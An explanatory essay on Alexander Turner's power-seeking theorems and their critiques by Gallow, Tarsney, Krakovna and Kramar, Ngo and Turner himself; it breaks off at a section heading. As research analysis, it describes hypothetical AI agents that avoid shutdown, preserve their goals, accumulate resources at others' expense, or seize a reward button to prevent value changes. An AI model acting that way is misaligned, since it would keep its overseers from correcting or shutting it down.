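# Critiques of the power-seeking theorems, including Alex Turner's own reservations

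## What the power-seeking theorems prove, and under what conditions

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about optimal decision-making that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and several colleagues proved from 2019 on. They concern simplified environments in which an agent moves between situations and collects rewards. When such an environment has certain symmetries, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Writers on AI risk have often cited the theorems as evidence that advanced AI will seek power over people. The main critics of that inference are the philosopher David Thorstad and Turner himself.

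The theorems build on an older idea from Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the general claim instrumental convergence. It holds that intelligent agents are likely to pursue some intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, whatever they ultimately want, because those goals serve so many different final goals.

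Both arguments were informal, and some researchers dismissed them as a projection of human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead studied what optimal behaviour looks like across all goals at once. Early versions of the paper assumed that the rewards of different states are independent draws from one distribution. The version published at the NeurIPS conference (2021) drops that assumption, and this section explains its theorems.

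### States, rewards and policies

The theorems apply to Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model an environment as states, actions and transitions between states. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen at one moment, an action is a move of the joystick, and the transitions include the movements of the ghosts, which end the game when they catch the player.

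A reward function assigns a number to each state. Pac-Man's usual score is one example, but other reward functions on the same maze could favour sitting in a corner or losing at once. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half and a reward two steps away counts a quarter. When γ is near 1, rewards far in the future count almost fully. An optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible under a given reward function, and the total it collects starting from a state s is that state's optimal value, V*(s).

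The model represents shutdown as a terminal state, where the agent stays forever and keeps receiving that state's reward. Shutdown is not inherently bad in the model, and for some reward functions it is the best state to be in.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they average the optimal value of a state over a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

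POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front is the inverse of that sum, so POWER is a weighted average of reward per step. Without the factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

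Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state has no choices left, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws. With n such states to choose from, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains only a reward function that rewards shutdown and nothing else, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. A claim that one state has more POWER than another must therefore specify the distributions for which it holds. In the theorems, such claims hold for "most" distributions.

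### What "most reward functions" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made by rearranging which state gets which reward. In an environment with three states, a function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the others has an orbit of three members, one for each state that could get the 1. Distributions over reward functions have orbits in the same sense.

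Turner and colleagues compare their definition of "most" to a vote. Each member of an orbit votes for whichever of two states, X or Y, has strictly more POWER under it, and abstains if they tie. X has at least as much POWER as Y for most reward functions if X gets at least as many votes as Y in every orbit. It follows that X has at least as much POWER as Y under at least half the members of every orbit.

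This standard is demanding because it must hold in every orbit, including those of carefully designed reward functions, but modest because only half of each orbit has to meet it. It also counts all members of an orbit equally. The authors note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others, so a result that holds for most members is not necessarily likely to hold in practice.

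### The two main results

The theorems compare sets of options. For each policy, Turner and colleagues record how much discounted time the agent spends in each state, and the set of all these records represents the agent's options from its current state. One set contains a relabelled copy of another if swapping the names of some states in pairs turns every record in the smaller set into a record in the larger one.

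If the options at one state contain a relabelled copy of the options at another, the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every discount rate. A companion result is that when the options down one path at a fork contain a relabelled copy of the options down the other, taking the path with more options tends to be optimal. "Tends to" again means that no orbit contains more reward functions favouring the other path than favouring this one.

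The proof pairs reward functions with each other. If a reward function makes the path with fewer options strictly better, swapping its rewards according to the relabelling reverses the preference, because the other path now offers everything that made the smaller one attractive. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favors the path with fewer options is matched with its own reward function that favors the path with more.

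In a small example of the counting, an agent at the start can either shut down or go right to a junction, where it can settle in A or B. γ is close enough to 1 that only the final state matters, and the three final states have rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

| Shutdown | A | B | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Go right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go right |
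| 1 | 3 | 2 | Go right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go right |

Four of the six assignments favour going right. The full orbit also permutes the rewards of the start and the junction. If all five rewards differ, this makes 120 assignments, and 80 of them, again two-thirds, favour going right. At a discount rate near 0 the advantage disappears, because the agent compares only the rewards of shutdown and the junction, and each is higher in half of the assignments.

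With n alternatives to shutdown, the share of reward functions that favour survival is n/(n + 1), or 99 in 100 when there are 99 alternatives. The 2021 theorem guarantees only half; Turner worked out the stronger bound afterwards. The share depends on how the modeller divides up the final states. If the modeller treats ten ways of being off as separate states, each with its own reward, the share falls to n/(n + 10).

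"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that symmetries holding at every discount rate are rare. Its main theorem therefore deals with agents that maximise average reward per step, for which only the long run counts. The relevant options for these agents are their possible destinations, each of which is either a state in which the agent stays or a loop that it follows forever. If one set of destinations contains a relabelled copy of another, and the two sets share no states with the remaining destinations, agents tend to end up in the larger set.

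It follows that these agents tend not to end up in any one resting state, provided they can reach another. This means little for an ordinary resting state. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room will tend not to idle for good in one given spot, though it may well pass through. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so if it tends not to end up there, it must tend not to enter. This is the sense in which Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies avoid shutdown.

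### More POWER does not always mean optimal

The two results do not combine into a law that agents always head for the states with the most POWER. Turner drew a conclusion of this kind from his earliest theorem and withdrew it in December 2019, in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had pointed out the mistake. The post's example is a student who can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because it keeps all three careers open. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, a college career is best two times in three, and the student then does best to go straight to college, because trade school would only delay it.

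The final paper keeps this correction. Its appendix describes an environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time when rewards are uniformly random. The two results coincide at forks where the actions lead to non-overlapping sets of destinations. The authors expect such forks to be common where actions are irreversible.

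### The conditions, and the dispute over them

The theorems require an environment with finitely many states and actions, an agent that observes the full state, and an exactly optimal policy. Turner and colleagues write that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the key conclusions to generalise. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument beyond optimal policies. Critics on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, objected to the remaining condition, the symmetry.

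One complaint was that people cited the theorems without knowing when they apply. Carlsmith told an audience in March 2022 (*Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*) that for a large class of objectives, a system has "a strong reason" to reach states with many more options. A commenter asked whether he understood the theorems and the environments they cover. The objection that developed on the two forums was that the theorems generally fail in stochastic environments, may fail where the states form cycles, and do not apply where an action can be reversed. The critic added that readers had to work through about twenty definitions to discover this.

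The critic is largely right about chance. The theorems allow random transitions, but the relabelled copy has to match exactly, including its probabilities. Suppose a ghost in Pac-Man moves at random. Running into the ghost leads to one final screen with certainty. Surviving leads to a spread of possible final screens, and no policy can make any single one of them certain. The options after surviving then contain no exact copy of the option of dying, so the theorem does not apply, even though survival plainly leaves the player more to do. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an illustration, but their claim about it holds only if the ghosts are predictable enough. They acknowledge in the final paper that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy. Turner has suggested that environments with almost the right symmetry should almost obey the theorems, but he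 and his colleagues left "almost similar" sets to future work in the 2021 paper.

The objection about cycles is too broad if it means that any cycle prevents the theorems from applying. The paper's running example includes two states between which the agent can alternate forever, and the theorems cover it. They may not apply when the loops reachable through one action can't be matched with loops reachable through the other. For example, if one action leads to a three-state loop and the other leads only to states where the agent stays put, no relabelling of states can map the loop onto one of those states, however many there are.

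The critic's best counterexample is a one-way street. A car can wait at any point or drive on, and the last point is equivalent to shutdown. Waiting preserves every option, so it has the most POWER. Yet if the street has five points with distinct rewards, the first is the best place to stop in only one case out of five. In the other four, an agent that cares about the long run drives on and gives up POWER. Turner accepted this description and replied that the theorems predict this behavior. A car that waits can still reach every destination open to a car that drives on, so the two sets of destinations overlap and the condition for a proper fork fails. He added that in four cases out of five the car still stops before the last point, and in that sense avoids shutdown.

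This example also supports part of the objection about reversible actions. If an agent can take a step and come back, it can reach the same destinations from either side of the step. The paper proves that when two states can each reach the other in one step, the difference in their POWER approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so a patient agent loses almost no POWER by making a move it can undo. The theorems matter mainly for choices that can't be undone, and many everyday choices can be.

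Turner's general reply was that survival is the case that matters, and that it meets the fork condition automatically because a dead agent can do none of the things a living one can. This guarantees that the two sets of destinations are separate, but it doesn't guarantee the exact copy, as the random ghost example shows. Turner rejected much of the criticism, pointing to environments such as Tic-Tac-Toe where he found the symmetries in place, but agreed that the paper needed to explain more plainly when its theorems apply. A draft had also suggested that a robot in a room with a vase would tend to avoid breaking it. The critic replied that every reward function that favours an intact vase has a mirror image that favours a broken one. Turner answered that he meant only that most agents would not break the vase at once, since an intact vase can still be broken later, and the final text includes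 the word "immediately" to make this clear.

Another exchange concerned what counts as a state. If the state includes a complete log of the agent's past actions, every action leads to an equally large tree of future states that no other action can reach. Each reward function that favours one action then has a counterpart that favours another, and the tendency to keep options open disappears. Turner agreed, but he thought the model artificial, because the log would have to keep recording the choices of a robot that no longer exists, and because the goals people give to machines seldom concern such a log. His reply is reasonable, but it relies on a view about which goals are realistic, which the orbit count was meant to avoid.

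### What the authors only conjecture

The theorems concern a single agent and its own options. Other people, if the model contains them at all, are part of the environment's transitions, and the theorems do not measure how much POWER they have. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from these results, conjecturing that, with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment." Arguments for catastrophe need this conjecture, and they would also have to show that the detriment amounts to disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues state that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they acknowledge that they have not yet formalized whether or when an agent that seeks POWER takes it away from others.

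## Whether counting reward functions predicts an agent's goals

Even where an environment meets all the conditions, the theorems describe a collection of reward functions, while a developer builds an agent with one goal. How the agent gets that goal determines whether a result about most of those reward functions is evidence about it.

### From a random draw to a count of relabellings

Critics objected to the independent random rewards in Turner's earliest theorems because nobody designs agents this way. The makers of Pac-Man, for example, gave points for eating dots rather than picking a random number for each possible screen. Even if seeking power is optimal for most random reward functions, that is no reason to expect it to be optimal for one that people designed.

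The 2021 theorems of Turner and colleagues partly answer this question because they hold for every kind of reward function. Turner compared the change from the earlier theorems to Minesweeper, a game in which the player clicks on tiles and loses by hitting a hidden mine. The earlier theorems were like knowing that half the tiles hide mines, which is little cause for worry if all the mines are on the right and the player clicks on the left. The later ones are like knowing that for every tile, either the tile itself or its reflection across the diagonal hides a mine, so the mines can't all be on the right.

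A developer may know a good deal about which reward functions to choose, and can use that knowledge to avoid the ones that lead to power-seeking. In the earlier example, an agent can end up in shutdown, A or B. Suppose the reward function a developer chooses gives the highest reward to shutdown with probability 90%, and to A and B with probability 5% each. Relabelling the states produces two other distributions, one with the 90% on A and one with it on B. Under both of these the agent goes right, to A or B, with probability 95%. Most distributions in the orbit therefore favour going right, even though the developer's own distribution makes shutdown optimal with probability 90%.

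Turner acknowledged that a majority of an orbit is not a probability. He still found the count troubling, because a relabelling can resemble a mistake in specifying the reward. Some mistakes may be like that, but many stay close to what the developer intended. For example, a developer who wants a robot to fetch books might accidentally reward it for fetching magazines, but is much less likely to swap the reward for fetching a book with the reward for being switched off.

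### The quitting game

To isolate the problem, a commenter on LessWrong proposed a game in which an agent can stop at any of T steps. There are T possible reward functions, each of which rewards stopping at a different step and gives nothing otherwise, and there is no discounting. At step t, stopping is optimal under one reward function. Continuing is optimal under another T − t, whose rewarded steps lie ahead, and the choice makes no difference under the remaining t − 1, whose rewarded steps have passed. Throughout the first half of the game, continuing is optimal under most reward functions.

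Suppose T is one million and a developer trains an agent to stop at step 436. At that step, continuing is optimal under 999,564 reward functions and stopping is optimal under one. The developer trains the agent with only that one, so the number of others doesn't make the agent harder to train. The commenter added that a room with a few extra atoms has vastly more possible states than the same room without them, so more reward functions have their highest-reward state in the fuller room. Yet nobody expects a trained agent to prefer the fuller room for that reason.

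The count does predict behaviour when someone actually assigns values at random. Another commenter described an experiment with chess programs, which look several moves ahead and score the resulting positions. The experimenters replaced the scores with random numbers and had a program play against itself at different search depths. The deeper searches consistently beat the shallower ones. They tended to choose moves that left their pieces more legal moves later, since a branch that ends in more positions is more likely to contain the highest random score.

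In the quitting game, the developer knows exactly what she wants and can write a reward that captures it. People who worry about advanced AI doubt that its developers will be in this position. If they are right, any prediction has to start from some distribution over the goals an agent might end up with, and different distributions give very different answers.

### Which goals to count

Turner himself showed how much the answer can vary, using an agent that flips one pixel of a black-and-white image at each step. One possible first move "kills" the agent, after which its actions no longer affect what it observes. The table compares this move with a nonfatal one for a four-pixel image and a 50-step episode.

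| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Share of relabellings that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image | 1 | At most 16 | At most 16 in 17 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹ | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The whole sequence of images and actions | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Half |

The environment is the same in every row. The goals in the last row have the same problem as the action log described earlier, because even a dead agent's useless button presses count as different outcomes. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such goals would tend to look like "random twitching."

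He had earlier made a similar concession about utility functions that assign a number to each possible history of the universe. He granted that drawing such functions uniformly might produce no instrumental convergence, but suggested that a simplicity prior might restore it. This prior gives more probability to functions that a short program can compute, and each extra bit of program length halves the probability.

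Turner later proved a limited result of this kind for reward functions. Adding code that swaps the rewards according to the environment's symmetry turns a program for a reward function that favours the option with less power into a program for one that favours the option with more power. If the added code is c bits long, the power-seeking functions together have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability of the others. This factor is about a thousandth at c = 10 and less than one part in 10³⁰ at c = 100.

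Turner first described c as a constant that did not depend on the environment, but withdrew this because the added code must describe the environment to find the right swap. The bound therefore gets weaker as environments get more complex. He expected the true share to be far larger than the bound, because many different swaps would work and each adds some probability. This is plausible, but he did not prove it. His theorem does show that some reasonably simple goals in these environments lead to power-seeking, but not whether such goals are more likely than goals that don't.

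### Rewards that depend on features

Another way to restrict the set of goals, besides simplicity, is to consider only reward functions that people would write in practice. Designers reward features that a program can detect, such as a touchdown in a football game or a solved Rubik's cube. Most relabellings of such a reward would give high values to scattered, unrelated states, and no designer would write them. Turner accepted this criticism and analysed the case where reward is a weighted sum of features, so that relabelling can only swap the weights.

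In his first example, going left leads to two final squares, both marked with triangles, and going right leads to three, marked with circles or stars. If each square can have its own reward, his theorem guarantees that at least half of the ways to rearrange the rewards favour going right. If reward depends only on the shape, there are three weights to rearrange, and the highest is on the circle or the star in two thirds of the arrangements, so the tendency to go right has a stronger guarantee.

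Features can also remove the guarantee. Suppose the features are a square's two coordinates, and the left path ends at (−1, −1) while the right path ends at (1, 1). An agent that puts negative weight on both coordinates goes left, and swapping the weights, which is the only way to rearrange them, doesn't make it go right.

Turner's larger example is the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that weights the resources an agent holds at the end. If at least one resource has a positive weight, a well-trained agent gathers as much of it as it can, which requires it to survive. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away. The prediction therefore depends on which weights a developer might plausibly choose. The counting argument works for a restricted set of goals if, for every plausible goal that favours the smaller set of options, the relabelled versions of that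 goal are also plausible. Turner expected this to hold in the relevant cases because developers can specify objectives very flexibly, but that is a testable judgement about engineering practice rather than part of the mathematics.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random, and finds that little follows from this. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each "world", a complete way things could turn out. The numbers are drawn so that every world has the same expected number, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes another. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

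Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This includes a choice between living and dying, if no further choices follow. When there are more than two acts, or further choices to come, he finds three biases.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. For this result, Gallow also assumes that each world's utility follows a normal distribution with the same spread. If an act could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, its expected utility is the average of four independent numbers, so it varies half as much as the utility of an act with a certain outcome. The certain act is therefore more often the best of several, and also more often the worst. Gallow sees no general link between this bias and power. For example, if the agent, Sia, made herself more intelligent, she might leave more to chance, because she can't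 foresee what her improved self would choose.

Another bias favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes and normally distributed desires, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. This is nearly the same as the quitting game, except that nobody has trained Sia to want a particular prize.

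The last bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires. If she keeps them, she can later pick whichever of two prizes she prefers, but if she changes them, she will certainly pick the first. Keeping them gives her the higher of two random values instead of a single one, and under the same normal assumption, the higher of the two exceeds the single value two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the underlying idea that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

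Gallow thinks these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence. An option can be more likely than its rivals and still be very unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. A bias towards further choices can also lead Sia to risk her survival. If she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives, random desires make her much more likely to play. And a world without humans might offer her fewer choices, since other agents tend to force her to make decisions.

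Gallow's results are persuasive about agents with random desires, but such desires have almost no structure. An agent that wants paperclips likes nearly all worlds with many paperclips, so learning that it likes one such world is good evidence that it will like another. Gallow's independence assumption excludes this pattern, and so excludes the kind of goal for which resources are most obviously useful. His conclusion that the biases are weak, like Turner's results about most reward functions, may therefore not apply to more realistic goals.

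Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replaces independence with a weaker condition. He allows any distribution that makes each assignment of utilities to outcomes as likely as every rearrangement of it and rules out no utility function in advance. Treating rearrangements as equally likely turns an orbit count into a probability. He justifies the condition as a description of ignorance, since someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to favour one outcome over another. His model also drops discounted rewards and allows any utility function over the final outcomes of a finite decision tree.

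Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but that this may be of limited use for prediction, because in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks all the available options without some knowledge of the agent's goals. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. He wrote partly in reply to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues on separate grounds that the theorems do not establish what the case for existential risk requires.

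It is reasonable to treat an agent's goal as unknown if nobody has tried to shape it, but developers do try. Tarsney replies that if most goals favour power, developers can't be extremely confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency to seek it, though he is unsure how hard the tendency will be to remove. A stronger conclusion would require examining which goals remain possible after training.

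### Goals that fit the training

DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give the best reply to the objection that nobody picks goals at random, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept that training shapes goals, but argue that it leaves a large set of goals open and that most goals in this set favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation.

They divide states into those the agent visits during training and those it doesn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's action in each visited state is optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the training levels always have a coin at the far end. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level both fit the agent's behaviour. They favour different actions only when someone moves the coin.

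Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in an unfamiliar state where one action is certain to lead to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, which Turner disputes, and that this goal is drawn uniformly from the training-compatible set. They also assume that the environment is finite, rewards are never negative, the discount rate is high, and the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training.

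The proof concerns states that the agent can keep revisiting. The expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted, grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1. It therefore exceeds 1 once the discount rate is high enough, whereas the agent collects the shutdown reward only once.

Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5, the recurring state has a reward of 2, and V is 2. Staying on earns 4, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying on earns 10 and shutdown earns 2, so the agent stays on. The same thing happens whenever shutdown was optimal, because its reward must have been the higher of the two, and after the swap the agent collects that higher reward more than once. Both states are new to the agent, so Krakovna and Kramar reason that the swap does not affect the training data and that the new goal is still in the training-compatible set.

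If there are n such recurring states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour avoiding it. A theorem by Turner and Tadepalli then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one or the other favour avoiding shutdown.

The step from the training data to the training-compatible set also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. If it could have reached one by acting differently, a high enough reward there would make its actual training behaviour suboptimal, and the swapped goal would drop out of the set. CoinRun meets this condition if the position of the coin is fixed for each level. The argument further requires shutdown itself to be new. If a developer includes shutdown in the training, this may constrain the reward that the agent attaches to it, and that reward can then no longer be swapped freely.

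The treatment of shutdown matters even more. In the 2021 theorems the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever, but here it receives the reward once. With V at 10 in the example above, staying on earns 20 before the swap and 50 after it, so the agent avoids shutdown either way. As the discount rate approaches 1, the agent comes to favour staying on under every goal that gives any positive reward to a recurring state, however few options there are. If all rewards were negative, the result would reverse, because staying on would bring a negative reward repeatedly and shutdown would bring one only once. Much of the conclusion therefore depends on assuming that rewards are never negative and that they stop at shutdown. The second assumption is reasonable for an agent that cares about its own future activity, but less so for one that wants the room to be clean, since the room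 stays clean after the robot is off.

The argument also still assumes a uniform draw, though from the smaller set of training-compatible reward functions. CoinRun itself is evidence against this assumption. A uniform draw would give states in unfamiliar levels arbitrary rewards, so the agent would head for arbitrary places. The trained agents instead ignored the displaced coin and ran competently to the end of the level, a simple generalisation that many training-compatible reward functions do not share. The proof also requires exchanging the rewards of two states while leaving all others unchanged, and a neural network that represents its goals through a limited number of features may be unable to do this.

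Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like future work to relax or investigate. Doing so would require a distribution over goals that reflects how networks generalise, and a simplicity prior is the natural candidate. No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that such a prior, restricted to goals that fit the training, puts most of its probability on goals that favour avoiding shutdown. In CoinRun, both simple goals that fit the training concern where the agent goes in the level, and neither has an obvious implication for whether it would avoid shutdown.

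## Turner's reservations about optimal policies, reward and trained networks

Krakovna and Kramar model a trained agent as acting optimally for whatever goal it has learned. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had already objected to this kind of model in an early online exchange with Turner about the theorems. Ngo thought it "misguided" to think about optimal policies at all, and used humans as an example. The optimal policy for human reproduction would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and people who had it would probably be born knowing enormous amounts, so we can learn nothing from it about how actual people behave.

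Turner replied that some training algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, so anyone who expects an AI to be dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should explain the difference. He also defended simplified models as a first step, just as a physicist can start with a spherical cow and then add the features of real cows that matter.

Ngo answered that almost none of the convergence proofs apply to neural networks, and that a simplified model can describe the wrong thing altogether. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which differs from skill even though it can produce the same answers in very simple cases. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in StarCraft but was confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

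Turner's best reply assumed only that an agent is capable, not that it is optimal. He could not predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he could predict that Kasparov would not let Turner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, people can usually find something better than shutdown for a randomly chosen reward function, so a capable agent should be able to as well. Turner granted that this reasoning has limits. If some convoluted series of actions turned an agent into a god, nearly every optimal agent would perform it, but a real agent might never discover it.

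That reply deals fairly well with the complaint that real agents fall short of the optimum, but not with Ngo's other complaint, that the goals a network learns may be very different from the reward functions people train it on. For example, training might readily produce agents that follow rules and rarely produce agents that plan towards outcomes. The rule-following agents could do well on almost any reward function without ever seeking power.

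Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right and that not listening to him was "a serious error" that greatly reduced the work's impact. He still thought the theorems were informative about agents that plan using an internal utility function, but not about the optimal policy for a reward function.

### What reward does during training

In 2022 Turner set out his own version of the problem in an essay arguing that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent tries to obtain. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights directly to make some actions more likely and others less likely. The classic example is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. PPO, an algorithm that developers have often used to train language models, is a variation on it. After each action, REINFORCE changes the weights as follows:

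θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π(a | s) for the probability that the network chooses action a in state s. Moving the weights a small step along the gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), makes that action more likely. G is the reward that followed the action, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α scales the steps. Reward therefore determines how far the weights move and whether the action becomes more or less likely.

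Suppose a robot's network has a single weight θ and picks up a piece of trash with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the probability is 50% and the gradient of its logarithm is 1/2. With α = 1 and no baseline, a reward of 2 moves θ to 1 and raises the probability to 73%. A reward of 4 moves θ to 2 and raises it to 88%, while a reward of 0 changes nothing. The calculation doesn't require the robot to know that rewards exist.

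Turner used a similar example, in which a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. As it does this, the robot's network is presumably recognising trash, steering towards it and gripping it, so the update from the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but that would mainly make it more likely to do so again. Its training has strengthened computations about trash, so it has no obvious motive to press the button. It even has a motive not to, since an agent that cared about the button would stop putting trash away. Turner thinks people usually avoid becoming addicted to pleasure for the same kind of reason.

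The argument depends on what the network is computing when the reward arrives. Turner granted that if someone eats pizza because they expect it to be rewarding, the reward strengthens that motive, and with enough repetition the person could come to care mainly about reward. In 2022 he saw no reason to expect a network to have such thoughts early in training. A robot that puts trash away in a blue room could equally well come to care about blue walls.

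The convergence proofs that Turner had once cited against Ngo do not settle the matter. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a large enough reward, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's state, and the agent would go and get it. A learning agent has to discover such rewards by trying things. One that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and real agents explore only a small part of what they could do.

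Turner argued that selecting agents that get a lot of reward does not specifically favor agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people do not aim for it.

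### What follows for the theorems

The theorems describe what is optimal under each reward function in a large collection. Applying them to a trained network requires deciding what the reward function represents. If it represents the reward used in training, the network may not be trying to maximise it, so a result about optimal policies does not directly describe the network's behaviour. If it represents the network's own goal, the theorems can describe an agent that plans well for that goal, but then the goals to count are the ones that training produces. Different reward functions may produce the same goal, and one reward function may produce different goals in different networks, so a result that holds for most reward functions need not hold for most learned goals.

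This weakens the inference from the theorems, but trained agents may still seek power. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, said the trash robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. Pope called this convergent power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Turner also relies on instrumental convergence when he argues that the robot would refuse to press the button, because he assumes that an agent with almost any goal has reason to preserve it.

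Other researchers disagreed about how unlikely reward is as a goal. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo agreed with Turner, arguing that reward is hard to learn as a goal because it is an abstract concept, remote from what a network directly observes. Paul Christiano replied that training data are all an AI ever observes, and that reward looks like one more kind of data with a central role. Ajeya Cotra, who had described how a model trained in this way might take over, put the chance that it would care about some version of reward at about 50%.

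Part of their disagreement concerned humans, who learn partly by reinforcement yet care about their children and friends. Turner took this as evidence that reinforcement learning tends to produce goals about the world. Christiano thought the evidence very weak, since evolution had selected humans to pursue things in the world and would probably have succeeded even if reinforcement learning usually produced reward-seekers. He said it moved his odds about neural networks by less than 10%. Turner suggested that people who cared only about the feeling of reward might have survived just as well. When another participant asked whether such people would sacrifice themselves for their children, Turner conceded that this was a good counterpoint.

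Cotra also defended the assumption of a reward-seeking agent as a useful test case. She argued that if even an agent that simply wants reward would take over, developers would have even less control over one that wants some unpredictable correlate of reward. Ngo rejected the idea that reward-seeking is the best case, because a network might learn human values.

### From optimality to retargetability

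Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper drops the assumptions that the agent is optimal, observes the full state and has finitely many options. Its remaining condition concerns how the agent, or the process that produces it, responds to a parameter such as a reward function. The agent or process is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, towards another, B, if whenever a parameter makes A more likely than B, some rearrangement of that parameter makes B more likely than A. Most versions of the parameter then make B at least as likely as A.

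The earlier example, in which an agent can shut down or go right to A or B, shows why optimality is unnecessary. For each procedure, the table shows how many of the six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 make shutting down more likely and how many make going right more likely.

| Procedure | Shut down | Go right | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest reward | 2 | 4 | 0 |
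| Choose at random among states with a reward of at least 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Always shut down | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the worst outcome avoids shutdown as often as one that seeks the best, because both respond to the rewards and two of the three states lie to the right. The procedure with a threshold is a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough. Some researchers had hoped satisficers would be safer than maximisers, but here the satisficer never favours shutdown. The procedure that always shuts down ignores the rewards, so it is not retargetable and the theorem does not apply to it. Turner concluded that alignment is hard in the expected utility framework because every procedure that depends only on expected utility is extremely retargetable, not because agents maximise too hard.

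For a trained network, the procedure is the whole training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a series of rooms. Whether training is retargetable there depends on what the learning algorithm can discover. If the agent never leaves the first room during training, a reward in a later room cannot teach it to go there. The same question arises for any real system, and it cannot be answered from the theorem without assumptions about exploration and how the network learns.

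Retargetability also doesn't settle the earlier question of which reward functions a developer is likely to use. The paper therefore warns only that retargetable training procedures "may" eventually produce agents that seek power over humans.

### Turner's verdict on his own papers
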